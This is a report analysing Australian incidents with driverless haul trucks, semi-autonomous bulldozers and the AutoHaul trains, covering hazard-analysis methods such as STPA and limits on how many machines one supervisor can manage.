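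A mine could use that information to protect the next truck, for example by automatically slowing the rest of the fleet wherever one truck's wheels slip. Roads wetted by water carts are even easier to handle, because the control system already tracks the carts and could set a speed zone on any road they had just sprayed. Rain is harder, but a rain gauge in the pit would at least not depend on someone remembering to call the control room.

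Slowing the trucks abruptly can itself cause problems. In the early days at Jimblebar, a truck travelling at 60 km/h would brake immediately on reaching a 20 km/h zone. Six of the driverless truck incidents in the mine's log involved speed zones that made trucks slow sharply. Another 38 involved lost communications. A truck that lost the network also stopped at once, and often left its lane while stopping. Trucks also slid out of their lanes when they suddenly detected objects.

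### Can a machine fail while working as designed?

Engineers who analysed the data from the July 2017 slide concluded that the truck had "operated as designed". Mining Magazine similarly attributed the Jimblebar collision to the road rather than a fault in the control system. Findings like these are useful because a mine can learn from them that replacing a sensor or repairing the brakes will not prevent the next slide.

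Findings that the trucks worked as designed are not very reassuring, though. A broken part usually affects one truck, while a design flaw affects every truck that runs the same software. If one truck slides off a wet ramp while working as designed, the next truck down the ramp will probably slide too.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote in the state code of practice that mines should be able to show that a system is "safe and performing as designed". The code treats these as separate requirements, and a truck that brakes as programmed but slides into another truck meets only the second.

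A system's operating conditions are the weather, road, network and task conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. A manufacturer could fairly argue that its trucks are safe on wet roads as long as the mine sets speed zones, and that a mine that sets none is using the trucks outside their operating conditions. On this view, the failure at Jimblebar was BHP's, which may matter a great deal in a dispute over who pays for the damage.

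But the argument works only if the mine can detect changed conditions and respond in time. The trucks could not detect a wet road before they reached it, and the people responsible for slowing them did not act before the collision. The trucks, the controllers and the speed procedure have to work together, so it makes sense to judge them together. Gaines's statement about Christmas Creek has the same problem. If a controller had mistakenly cleared the truck to reverse, the software might have had no fault, but the mine's system for moving trucks safely would still have failed.

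Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend that mines add methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis to the usual search for parts that might break. Analysts use this method to find commands that can be dangerous in some circumstances even when the machine carries them out perfectly. For example, a command to brake hard may save a life on a dry road but send a truck into the oncoming lane on a wet one.

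### When stopping is the safe response

Stopping is a sensible default for a truck that has lost its network connection. The controller can no longer see where the truck is or send it instructions, and the truck no longer receives the positions of staffed vehicles nearby. If it kept driving, only its own sensors would protect the people around it.

A truck has to brake as hard as it can when a person is in front of it. When it has only lost the network, the road ahead is often clear, and no other driverless truck may enter the stretch it has reserved, so it could use some of that stretch to slow down gently. On a flat road at 40 km/h, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared stops a truck in about 25 metres and needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.25. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes about 62 metres but needs a coefficient of only 0.1, so the truck is much less likely to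 slide.

The drawback is that a staffed vehicle could pull into the reserved stretch while the truck travels those extra 37 metres, and the truck would have to detect it without the network. A mine might accept that risk on a wet ramp with little traffic, but not beside a busy loading area. Better radio coverage, or low speeds where the signal is poor, would avoid some of these choices.

A truck also has to remain safe after it stops. At Christmas Creek, the truck reportedly stopped without trouble and caused the damage only when it moved again. Requiring the system to confirm the position of every nearby vehicle before any truck restarts after an outage might have prevented that, depending on what went wrong. Such a rule would slow production at a mine with frequent dropouts, and someone would often have to go out to the trucks, which can also be dangerous. WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following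 unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021) describes two trucks that stopped "as per protocol for loss of communications" and then drove forward as workers tried to board them.

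## Driverless trucks that moved off as workers boarded them

On 29 December 2019, two driverless trucks in an open pit in Western Australia drove forward as workers tried to board them. Nobody was hurt. DMIRS published its account, Significant Incident Report No. 286, nearly 17 months later.

A communications trailer that supplied wireless coverage to part of the pit failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff believed the outage had cut off both the trucks and the staffed vehicles nearby, so they sent two operators to drive the trucks away by hand.

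The trucks were still in contact with the control system, which was keeping them clear of the safety bubbles around nearby light vehicles that had dropped off the network. The trucks were in exception mode, ready to drive on as soon as the bubbles disappeared.

Staff then gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area, which removed their bubbles from the system. As the operators reached the trucks, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into a cab, braked and switched the truck to manual mode. The other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

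| Action | What staff believed | What was true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending operators to board the trucks | The trucks had lost contact and could not drive themselves | The trucks were in contact and in exception mode | Two people stood beside trucks that could restart |
| Deactivating the first light vehicles | No driverless truck in the area could resume | The vehicles' bubbles were holding the trucks | Fewer bubbles held the trucks |
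| Deactivating the last light vehicle | No driverless truck in the area could resume | Only this vehicle's bubble still held the trucks | Both trucks drove off |

The regulator's public database summary, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, also presents the mistaken belief as fact. It states that the two trucks had "lost communication", so anyone who read only that summary would think the trucks had driven off while out of contact.

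### Why a stopped truck may not be safe to approach

A truck in exception mode can restart by itself, but a suspended truck cannot. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues call suspension a "virtual lockout" in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. The term comes from the factory practice of locking a machine's power off before anyone works on it. When a worker suspends a truck, its symbol on the screen and the mode light on the truck both change.

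At a workshop held the day after DMIRS approved its report, nine people from the mining industry described how to approach a truck that has stopped in the field. Workers lock the area around the truck in the software, then shut down the engine by remote control. Extra lights on the front of the truck show that the engine is off and the brakes are on. Anyone on foot also needs a lookout or a portable emergency stop. Trucks parked on a slope need a separate risk assessment because they could roll.

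Even these steps leave gaps. Workers can see the edge of the locked area on a vehicle's screen but not on the ground, so they can easily wander out of it. A portable emergency stop may not work where radio coverage is poor.

The trucks at the mine in Report 286 might have been dangerous even if the staff had been right about the network, because a truck that has lost contact may start moving when contact returns, as one did at Goonyella in 2023. It would be safer to suspend every stopped truck before approaching it, no matter why it stopped.

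A truck that really has lost contact cannot receive a remote command to suspend, but trying the command would still be useful. If the truck's light changed, the workers would know that it was in contact and now suspended. If nothing happened, they would know to stay back until someone could immobilise it another way. In December 2019, the trucks would probably have accepted the command, which would have exposed the staff's mistake before anyone walked up to the trucks.

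### Contributory causes and required actions

The first direct cause DMIRS lists is that the operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control. This is accurate but could make the operators sound careless. Colleagues had sent them to trucks that everyone thought could not drive, and someone else's command set the trucks moving.

The contributory causes included the trucks being in exception mode rather than suspended, and staff not clearly understanding how the trucks behaved in each mode. The operators did not notice the mode lights, which could have warned them. People who think they know why a truck has stopped have little reason to check its lights.

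DMIRS adds that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to danger. Something similar happened with semi-autonomous underground loaders at Northparkes, an Australian mine, according to an earlier case study that Haight and Burgess-Limerick summarise. The people supervising the loaders had to acknowledge every fault message, including many that mattered only to engineers. They grew so used to the messages that at least one person failed to react to a critical error. In response, the mine cut the number of alarms.

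Another contributory cause was that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. A light vehicle's safety bubble is meant to protect its occupants, but this one was also protecting two operators standing elsewhere, and the person who deactivated the vehicle had no reason to suspect that.

Participants in the workshop run by Hassall and colleagues saw further problems with overrides. Only one person in the pit needs to confirm that a stopped truck's path is clear, and somebody else could enter the area a moment later. If several trucks have stopped, the controller may release the wrong one. Frequent false stops also make people complacent. Some overrides, such as restarting the fleet after an emergency stop, need a special code, and a mine could also require one for deactivating a vehicle near stopped trucks.

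The trucks did not detect the operators either. According to the workshop participants, a truck that leaves exception mode usually travels some distance before it can recognise obstacles again. Obstacle detection is so weakest just as the truck sets off, when someone who has come to recover it is likely to be nearby. The horn was the only remaining protection, and it gave the operators enough time to react.

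The remaining contributory cause was that the network had little backup. A second source of coverage might have kept the light vehicles in contact, and then nobody would have needed to go near the trucks.

DMIRS told mines to review how people board driverless trucks. It wanted procedures based on the manufacturers' recommendations, training with assessments, and checks that workers follow their training. It said mines should define the states in which a truck is safe to approach, and workers should be able to recognise those states in the field. DMIRS also called for robust networks and for a risk assessment wherever staff may override a safety control. It asked mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control or in a "follow me" mode.

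Most of these actions depend on people following a procedure correctly. In the state's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum ranks such measures below those that remove a hazard altogether. By that standard, moving the truck remotely is the best option listed, because nobody has to board it. But remote control needs a working network, so it would not help with a truck that had truly lost contact.

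### A worker takes over before the truck is visible to others

A takeover can also go wrong after the worker is safely in the cab. On 3 October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp at another pit in the Western Australian records, and the mine created a single lane for other trucks to pass it. A worker who came to recover the truck drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided.

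As Haight and Burgess-Limerick explain, the first truck's site awareness equipment had not yet started broadcasting its position, so the second truck had no information about where the first truck was. The worker could not see the second truck coming from behind to pass, and nothing in the cab showed that the equipment was not ready. When the worker pulled into the lane, the second truck was too close to stop.

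A warning light in the cab might have helped, but the worker would have had to notice it. An interlock that kept the truck parked until it was broadcasting would have been more reliable. The mine could also have closed the passing lane until the worker and the control room had both confirmed that the truck was visible to the system. That would have held up traffic on the ramp, but probably not for long.

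In the 2019 near miss, the operators thought the trucks could not drive themselves when they could. In 2018, the worker had control of the truck, but the control system had not yet registered the change. Mines need a way to confirm who or what is in control before anything moves, as do railways whose staff have to rescue failed trains.

Workers may also be out of practice when they take over. In February 2018, a worker calibrating a driverless truck drove it a short distance and parked, but the truck rolled forward into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest the worker may have lost some driving skill, although the summary they quote does not establish this.

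People also confuse the modes of other automated machines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injury and near-miss records from US mines between 2010 and 2020 and found 76 that mentioned automation. None involved automated mining equipment. Most involved machines such as conveyors, doors and palletisers. In most cases, someone had switched modes by accident or did not know which mode the machine was in. Some people suffered broken arms or legs.

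### Looking for unsafe commands

Haight and Burgess-Limerick present the 2018 collision and the 2019 near miss as examples of a system becoming dangerous without any part of it failing. That description doesn't quite fit 2019, because the communications trailer did fail. But the immediate effect of that failure was to stop two trucks, which is normally safe, and the danger came from what people did next, using functions that worked.

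In Failure Mode and Effects Criticality Analysis, a common way to look for hazards, analysts list the parts of a system, work out how each could fail, and rank the failures by their effects. An analyst studying this mine would probably have listed the trailer and noted that trucks stop when it fails, but would have had less reason to examine the command to deactivate a vehicle, since that command worked as intended.

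System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the commands instead. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, as designed, and tow trucks had to haul the cars off the decks.

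An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Find the reasons why someone, or some software, might give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one.

For the 2019 near miss, the loss to prevent is a death or injury, and the dangerous state is a driverless truck moving while someone is boarding it or standing in its way. The controller gives commands through the control system and gets information from the screen and from people on the radio. One of the commands is to deactivate a light vehicle. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which apply to this one as follows:

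| How the command can be unsafe | Deactivating a light vehicle |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The bubble of a vehicle that has left the pit keeps trucks waiting, and staff may try riskier ways to move them |
| Someone gives it in the wrong circumstances | The bubble is holding a truck that a worker is boarding, and the truck drives off |
| Someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff deactivate the vehicle before they have suspended the truck |
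| It lasts too long or stops too soon | This does not apply to a single command, but reactivating the vehicle too late could leave its driver without a bubble |

Leveson and Thomas want analysts to describe the actual circumstances first and leave what people believe for the last step. Here, the unsafe command is deactivating a light vehicle while its bubble is keeping a truck stopped and a worker is boarding that truck. A controller might give this command because they believe the truck has lost contact. An analyst who started from that belief would have thought the command harmless.

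The analyst then turns the unsafe command into a rule that a controller must not deactivate a vehicle while its bubble is holding a truck that someone is boarding. This rule is hard to follow because the controller has to know which bubble is holding which truck and where everyone on foot is. A better option would be for the software to suspend any truck that a bubble is holding before it removes the bubble. Someone would then have to check the area and release each truck. This would reduce production somewhat, but staff presumably deactivate vehicles much less often than trucks stop for dust or traffic.

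An analyst using STPA would include the unsafe command even though the truck sounds its horn before moving. Leveson and Thomas assume the worst case, in which a safeguard may not work or may not be enough. Even with the horn, a worker halfway up the side of a truck might not get clear in time.

### Does the method find more hazards?

Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. Leveson created STPA, so other researchers' findings are a useful check. Hassall and colleagues ran three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from industry, and had them try four methods. They concluded that no single method was enough.

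Participants rated STPA the hardest of the four to learn, at 3.25 out of 5. They gave it 3.83 for effectiveness, just behind the 3.96 for Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience, which looks at how people are likely to make decisions. The two older methods scored 3.78 and 3.70. These differences are too small to mean much with so few participants, and the researchers had no follow-up survey from the haul truck workshop.

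The haul truck workshop also showed that brainstorming, a simpler method, can find this kind of hazard. Participants identified the danger of a truck moving off as someone approached, and listed failure to suspend the truck as a cause, but not a colleague deactivating another vehicle. Brainstorming depends on people remembering or imagining what could go wrong, whereas STPA would have led them to the cause they missed if they had worked through every command.

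They had time to analyse only a few commands. One was pausing or suspending a truck before approaching it, and they marked mistakes with this command as a high priority. But they noted that workers could approach a faulted truck without suspending it, after speaking to the control room and checking the mode lights. This exception is risky because it relies on people knowing why the truck has stopped, which people got wrong in December 2019.

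Western Australian mines may not come across STPA in the guidance they use. The state's code of practice suggests several ways to identify hazards, but STPA is not among them. The suggestions include hazard and operability studies, which look for departures from how a process should run, and layers of protection analysis, which checks whether there are enough safeguards. DMIRS referred mines to this code at the end of Report 286.

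## Wilpinjong, 2019: one supervisor and three semi-autonomous bulldozers

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into an excavator at Wilpinjong, a Peabody Energy coal mine in New South Wales, and kept trying to reach its programmed position for about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was in the cab but was not injured. A trainee was supervising three bulldozers from a control room in a trailer, under instruction from an experienced operator. The trainee was looking for a fault on one of the other bulldozers.

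The main account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). It is unusually detailed, probably because the regulator was looking for causes rather than evidence for a prosecution. Peabody and worker representatives sat on the investigation team.

### Slots and passes

Bulldozers at Wilpinjong push away the rock that covers the coal, working in parallel lanes called slots. On the day of the collision, their work area was about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide, with 30 slots.

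The person in the control room assigns a bulldozer to a slot and makes the first push by remote control, which gives the system the shape of the ground. The bulldozer then repeats the push by itself, reversing to the back of the slot each time. After 12 passes without intervention, it waits until the person reconnects. It also stops and reports a fault if it does not move as expected.

A staffed excavator has to work in the same area to clear the rock at the back of the slots, below a steep face called the highwall. The excavator normally clears one half of the area while the bulldozers work in the other, and then they swap. It piles the cleared rock into a bank between itself and the slots.

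### The collision

At the start of the shift, the excavator's operator saw a bank behind slot 16. Later that morning, a production supervisor sent the operator to build another bank along the top of the highwall. After a meal break, the operator discussed the rest of the shift with the trainee and the trainer, but nobody mentioned where each bulldozer was working. The operator believed all three had moved to the southern end, but only two were there and the third was in slot 16.

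The excavator moved south along the highwall, pulling down loose rock. Heaps of excavated material restricted the operator's view of the bulldozers, and the bank now ended before it reached slot 16. At about 1.40 pm, the excavator passed the end of the bank, facing away from the slot, as the bulldozer was reversing. *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), an early account by the NSW Resources Regulator, gives the bulldozer's speed as about 7 km/h.

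The bulldozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the highwall, then hit it several more times. The bulldozer could not recognise the excavator and treated it as ground to drive over. It stopped only after its tracks had slipped for five seconds, which the control system counted as a fault.

The excavator operator tried to radio the control room, but other people were using the channel. By the time the operator got through on another channel, the bulldozer had stopped. Radioing the control room was the operator's only way to stop the bulldozer, whereas every vehicle in Komatsu's haulage system has an emergency stop button.

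The mine had previously used larger excavators for this work. This excavator's cab was at about the same height as the heavy steel ripper box on the back of the bulldozer, so a blow from a slightly different angle could have hit the operator.

### Why nobody saw the excavator on the screen

Each bulldozer carried four cameras, one of them facing backwards. When the trainee selected a bulldozer, its four views filled the main screen, and a small side panel showed two views from each of the others. Just before the collision, the trainee was watching one of the southern bulldozers. When the other one stopped pushing, the trainee selected it to find out why, while the bulldozer in slot 16 stayed in the side panel.

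Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce the screen as it looked at that moment. They conclude that the trainee had the necessary information, but not in a form that made it easy to follow what was happening. They call it "understandable" that the trainee did not foresee the collision.

The bulldozer was travelling at 7 km/h and covered its last 20 metres in about ten seconds. To prevent the collision, the trainee would have had to look away from the fault, pick out the right small picture and realise that the excavator was inside the slot. Excavators regularly work behind the slots, so seeing one in a rear view would not have been alarming. The trainer was also there, but was probably watching the same fault.

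The system also drew the trainee's attention to the wrong bulldozer. The one that had stopped pushing needed the trainee's input, though a stopped bulldozer only reduces production somewhat. A reversing bulldozer can kill someone, but the one in reverse gave no sign of trouble until its tracks slipped.

Other displays could have helped. Cameras around the site gave the control room an overhead view, but staff had not reset them, and the feed shared a screen with another system. The map could not show the excavator because the excavator lacked the Caterpillar system that tracked the bulldozers, and a damaged sensor had disabled its Leica positioning unit.

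### A written rule and a missing bank

The mine had two geofences, one inside the other. The outer one sounded an alarm when a vehicle with Leica equipment crossed it, and the inner one stopped any semi-autonomous bulldozer that started to leave. Neither could have prevented this collision because, according to the NSW Resources Regulator, the excavator was allowed inside both boundaries and stayed there throughout its work that day.

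Inside the geofences, the bank was the only physical barrier between the excavator and the bulldozers. It was unreliable because the bulldozers moved so often, at least five times by remote control between 6.30 am and 1.30 pm. A production supervisor and a mine examiner had inspected the area that morning, but the mine's inspections missed the gap.

Slot 16 had no bank to keep the excavator out, only a written rule that a staffed machine should not operate in a slot that a bulldozer was using. To follow the rule, the operator had to know which slots were in use, but the conversation after the meal break had not covered that. More training might have helped, since not all workers had learned the latest procedures, but a well-trained operator who was wrong about where the bulldozers were could still have broken the rule.

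The mine had started with one semi-autonomous bulldozer in 2015, and had three by 2017 and four by 2018. In its risk assessment, the mine did not consider whether more bulldozers, moving more often, called for more protection. It identified collision avoidance equipment for staffed machines as an option, but decided that this was not reasonably practicable.

After the collision, the mine installed such equipment on the excavator. A bulldozer now triggers an alert 25 metres from the excavator's centre and stops at 20 metres. At 7 km/h it covers those five metres in less than three seconds, so the protection comes almost entirely from the automatic stop. A bulldozer also stops if the excavator enters its slot. Everyone who enters the area carries a device that can stop all the semi-autonomous bulldozers within 400 metres, and staffed machines must stay at least two slots away from a slot in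 use.

The mine then decided it no longer needed the banks. That makes the excavator's positioning equipment much more important, and on the day of the collision its Leica unit was broken. Staff now check before each shift that the new systems are on. A physical bank would still work when the electronics fail, so keeping the banks as well might have been wiser.

None of the changes reduced the number of bulldozers each person supervised. This is defensible, because an automatic stop works no matter how many machines the supervisor is watching.

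### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. The usual estimate is:

machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time it needs from a person) + 1

If a machine can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can handle 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 machines. While the first machine runs alone, the person has time to help four others for five minutes each.

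The formula comes from a group at Brigham Young University. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives it from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. In the example, this share is 5 ÷ 25, or one-fifth, so five robots take up all of the person's time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), presents the result as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently.

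Crandall and colleagues define the time a robot can be left alone as the time before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold or a more cluttered environment shortens this time, so the same robot can have a different fan-out at another site or under a manager who expects more from it.

### When two machines need help at once

In the example with five machines, the person is never idle, and each machine needs help exactly when the person has finished helping the previous one. In real work the times vary, so two machines will sometimes need help at the same time and one will have to wait.

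Suppose that both times vary randomly around the averages in the example, following exponential distributions, and that the person helps one machine at a time. A standard queueing model gives these results:

| Machines | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 1.0 minutes |
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes |

With five machines, the average wait for help is longer than the help itself. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in this example can handle at most four machines.

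Cummings and Mitchell revise the formula by adding the waiting time to the time a machine needs from a person. If machines wait five minutes on average, the answer falls from five to 20 ÷ (5 + 5) + 1 = 3. Waiting includes both the time a machine spends in a queue behind another and the time before the person notices that it needs help. People can miss a problem because they are overloaded or bored.

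They tested this in a simulation where one person supervised four military drones. Including the waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from problems the person hadn't noticed. Even when the system was highly automated and the person handled only exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

Later research mostly points the same way. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate how many robots one person can manage. It distinguishes how long a robot can actually run alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The larger the gap, the fewer robots the supervisor manages in practice. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, however, reports that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out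 estimate. That study used mathematics and simulation to examine rules for choosing which robot to help next. The results may differ because real supervisors overlook things that a simulated one would not.

### A machine that never asks for help

The trainee at Wilpinjong had three bulldozers, which is not many by these estimates. Only one needed help, and it got help promptly. The bulldozer in slot 16 was performing well by the usual measure, because it was completing its passes without waiting for anyone, until it hit the excavator.

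Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge a version of this problem. A robot's performance at a given moment can be misleading, because it may be approaching its target quickly while driving into a dead end. Fan-out estimates how many machines a person can keep productive, which may be much larger than the number that person can stop from hitting somebody.

Suppose the trainee had been the only protection against a collision, each bulldozer could safely go unwatched for ten seconds, and checking its cameras took five seconds. The formula gives 10 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3 bulldozers, but the trainee would then have had no time to find a fault or answer the radio. Letting a bulldozer make twelve passes alone is reasonable for keeping the work on track, but twelve is far too many if an excavator's safety depends on a person watching.

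### What mines have settled on

Crews at Northparkes, the mine with semi-autonomous underground loaders, found that three loaders per person worked best, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. One person could control four but found it too tiring. The loaders need a lot of attention because someone fills each bucket by remote control. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also watched a person in Brisbane supervise semi-autonomous bulldozers at a Queensland coal mine about 600 miles away. Operators there trained with two bulldozers and gradually worked up to four.

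A haul truck controller with 25 trucks could give each one at most 2.4 minutes of attention an hour, even with no breaks or other tasks. That would leave little time to deal with a storm and a failing network on the same night.

Controllers also do work that the formula does not count. Much of it comes from people who call by radio or telephone and cannot tell whether the controller is busy. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a controller who was still clicking through menus to deal with one radio call when another came in, and who had to ask the second caller to repeat the request.

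They also quote a researcher, Chirgwin, who observed several control rooms. Some controllers went as long as six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody could replace them. They had to write shift reports although the software already recorded a lot of data. Several had expected automation to make their work easier, but it made it harder. An experienced trainer said that "burn-out is a big thing" among controllers, and when they leave, the remaining ones have even more to do. Under these conditions, it is risky to rely on a controller noticing something in a small picture, although these observations do not establish that overworked controllers cause more accidents.

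### How jobs changed when the trucks lost their drivers

For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 employees face to face at a mine in Western Australia. Workers had far less truck driving to do and had learned computer skills instead. The mine had created new roles and redefined old ones.

The work left for people included building the virtual model of the mine, calling trucks into the loading area and clearing objects that the trucks had detected. A driver could often have judged these objects through the windscreen. Workers also had to improvise when events occurred that the designers had not planned for.

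The sample is small and from one mine, so it cannot show how common these changes are. But the tasks match what controllers elsewhere describe. In an earlier interview by the same researcher, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, one controller recalled that a staffed mine had 40 truck drivers who could think for themselves. With driverless trucks, the problems those drivers would have solved themselves go to the control room, and the controller called the work "relentless".

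## Rio Tinto, 2024: a driverless train hits the train it was sent to recover

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a driverless Rio Tinto train ran into the back of a line of stationary ore wagons about 80 km from Karratha, a town in the Pilbara. The collision damaged 22 wagons and three locomotives but injured nobody. The stationary wagons belonged to another driverless train, which had separated four hours earlier, and a crew was preparing to haul them away.

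The fullest account is the Mining and Energy Union's *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024), published four days later. The union represents the rail workers and was in dispute with Rio Tinto over what happened, so its account is not neutral.

According to the union, the first train had three locomotives and 240 loaded wagons. At 8.05 pm on 12 May, it separated between the 18th and 19th wagons while heading north through the Chichester Range. Drivers took the front part away, which left 222 wagons on the line. A relief locomotive was to couple to their northern end. At about 12.10 am, a mayday call warned the crew of a potential collision. At about 12.23 am, a second loaded driverless train came from the south and hit the rear of the wagons. *Rio Tinto's Galah collision wrecks* (Pilbara Railways, 2024), an enthusiast's blog post, gives the same time for the collision.

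If these times are right, somebody knew of the danger for about 13 minutes, and the train still did not stop. At 50 km/h, it would have covered nearly 11 km in that time. The public accounts do not explain why it kept going. Controllers may have tried to stop the train and failed, or the mayday call may have come later than the workers remembered.

### Which train hit the wagons

The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) first said that a recovery train had reportedly hit the ore train it was sent to fetch. *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (MacNamara, 2024) quotes this statement and one from Rio Tinto, which said only that an autonomous train had hit stationary wagons. But it also describes the moving train as reportedly carrying ore to port, which a train on its way to recover another would not be doing.

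ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023–2024* no longer mentions a recovery train. It says an autonomous train hit "a loaded standing rake", meaning a set of coupled wagons. This fits the union's version, so the first statement was probably a mistake made in the hours after the collision. The difference matters because a recovery train is supposed to approach a disabled one, and its driver might misjudge the last few metres, whereas a loaded train with no part in the rescue should have stopped well before the wagons.

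Accounts also differ on why the first train separated. ONRSR initially attributed it to a mechanical failure. The union says AutoHaul applied too much power as the train crossed the top of a climb, which pulled out a coupling. Both could be right, since a coupling broken by too much power is still a mechanical failure. The union also says trains regularly separate at this spot. If so, Rio Tinto could have foreseen the need to recover trains there and had good reason to make that work safe.

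### Whether anyone was in danger

Rio Tinto said there were "no people within the vicinity of the incident". The Mining and Energy Union disputed this the next day in *Workers lucky to be alive after automated Rio Tinto iron ore train* (2024), which describes five workers leaving the broken-down train after the mayday call. The union's fuller account three days later describes six workers, two on board and four within metres of the train.

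The company and the union may partly disagree about what "vicinity" means. If the whole train was the usual 2.4 km long, the 222 wagons left on the line would have stretched for about 2.2 km. The crew were at the northern end, far from the impact, but they were working on the train that was hit. A heavy blow can push wagons together along a train, so someone standing between the wagons and a relief locomotive might have been in danger even at that distance. The union also points out that a train can separate anywhere along its length. If this one had separated near the back, the crew might have been working where the wagons derailed.

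The mayday call, as the union quotes it, did not identify the approaching train or give its direction. The workers thought it might be about the relief locomotive. On a shorter train, people who believed that could have run towards the approaching train.

Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims, according to Mining Monthly's *Latest Pilbara train crash caused by "catastrophic failure of Rio Tinto safety regime"*. The union said the company had not asked any of the six workers for a witness statement in the days after the collision. It also said the locomotives had spilled thousands of litres of diesel into a drinking water catchment. OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* reports that the state's water utility saw no immediate threat to the reservoir.

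### An investigation with no published findings

ONRSR opened an investigation into whether the way Rio Tinto introduced changes to its railway (its "project change management practices") had affected the safety of the autonomous system. It also reviewed the company's immediate response and carried out follow-up inspections. The investigation was still running when ONRSR wrote its report for the year to June 2024.

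ONRSR's *Annual Report 2024–2025* does not mention the collision in its account of investigations. The regulator completed 19 investigations that year and laid charges in three, none over this collision. Another 33 were still open on 30 June 2025. The Rio Tinto case could be among these, or ONRSR could have closed it without announcing a result. The regulator issued no safety alerts to the industry that year. Its *Rail Safety Report 2023–2024* counts five collisions on running lines, presumably including this one, but does not name them.

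No findings appear to be public, so the cause of the collision remains unconfirmed. The union's explanation is plausible and specific, but it is only what the union believes the controllers did.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the federal accident investigator, did not investigate the collision, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. An ATSB investigation might have settled the matter. The ATSB did investigate a low-speed collision between two BHP ore trains in a yard at Port Hedland ten weeks earlier. Its summary that December, *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024), explains why a driver who had been sleeping badly ran into a stationary train. There is no comparable public explanation of why Rio Tinto's driverless train hit 222 loaded wagons on a main line.

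### Earlier AutoHaul derailments

AutoHaul trains had derailed before. A derailment on the Gudai-Darri line on 3 September 2022 involved 20 wagons at the rear of a train, according to *Australian Transport Safety Bureau*, a page of headlines from Mining Monthly. In June 2023, about 30 wagons derailed roughly 20 km from Dampier, according to *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed*. An empty train derailed about 120 km south of Dampier on 11 February 2024.

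The public accounts give no confirmed cause for any of these incidents. After the 2023 derailment, ONRSR's preliminary findings reportedly suggested that the onboard safety systems had performed as intended (ICT Career, *Driverless train derails*). After the February 2024 derailment, a Rio Tinto manager said that AutoHaul had "worked as required" (QMEB, *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry*).

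There is too little information to count these derailments as failures of automation. Broken rails, worn wheels and tracks that buckle in the heat can derail any train, with or without a driver. But the company's statement does not rule out automation, because software can work as required and still brake or pull in a way that strains a long train. The May 2024 collision is different because a system that should keep trains apart did not stop one from running into another, whatever the reason.

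### What an on-site override does

Signalling normally keeps a train out of track that another train occupies, but a relief locomotive has to enter the stretch where the disabled train is standing. Somebody has to suspend the protection for that locomotive only and replace it, usually with a driver who approaches slowly and can see the train ahead.

Rio Tinto's version is the on-site override. The union says the company had recently introduced it to prevent accidents when relief locomotives approach disabled trains, after a collision at Marandoo, elsewhere on its network. A controller sends the override to an attended train, which has a driver either at the controls or on board and ready to take over. The driver must then contact the lead shunter, who is in charge of coupling, and stop short of the protected area around the crew.

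The union believes that controllers sent the override to the loaded driverless train by mistake. If they did, the override made the line much more dangerous, because the signals no longer protected that train and it had no driver to talk to the shunter or notice the wagons. The override would have made the line safer if they had sent it to the right train.

Rio Tinto suspended the override while the investigation continued, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited in Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). The union takes the suspension as tacit confirmation of its account. The suspension suggests that the company had doubts about the override, but a careful operator would suspend a suspect procedure before knowing whether it caused the collision.

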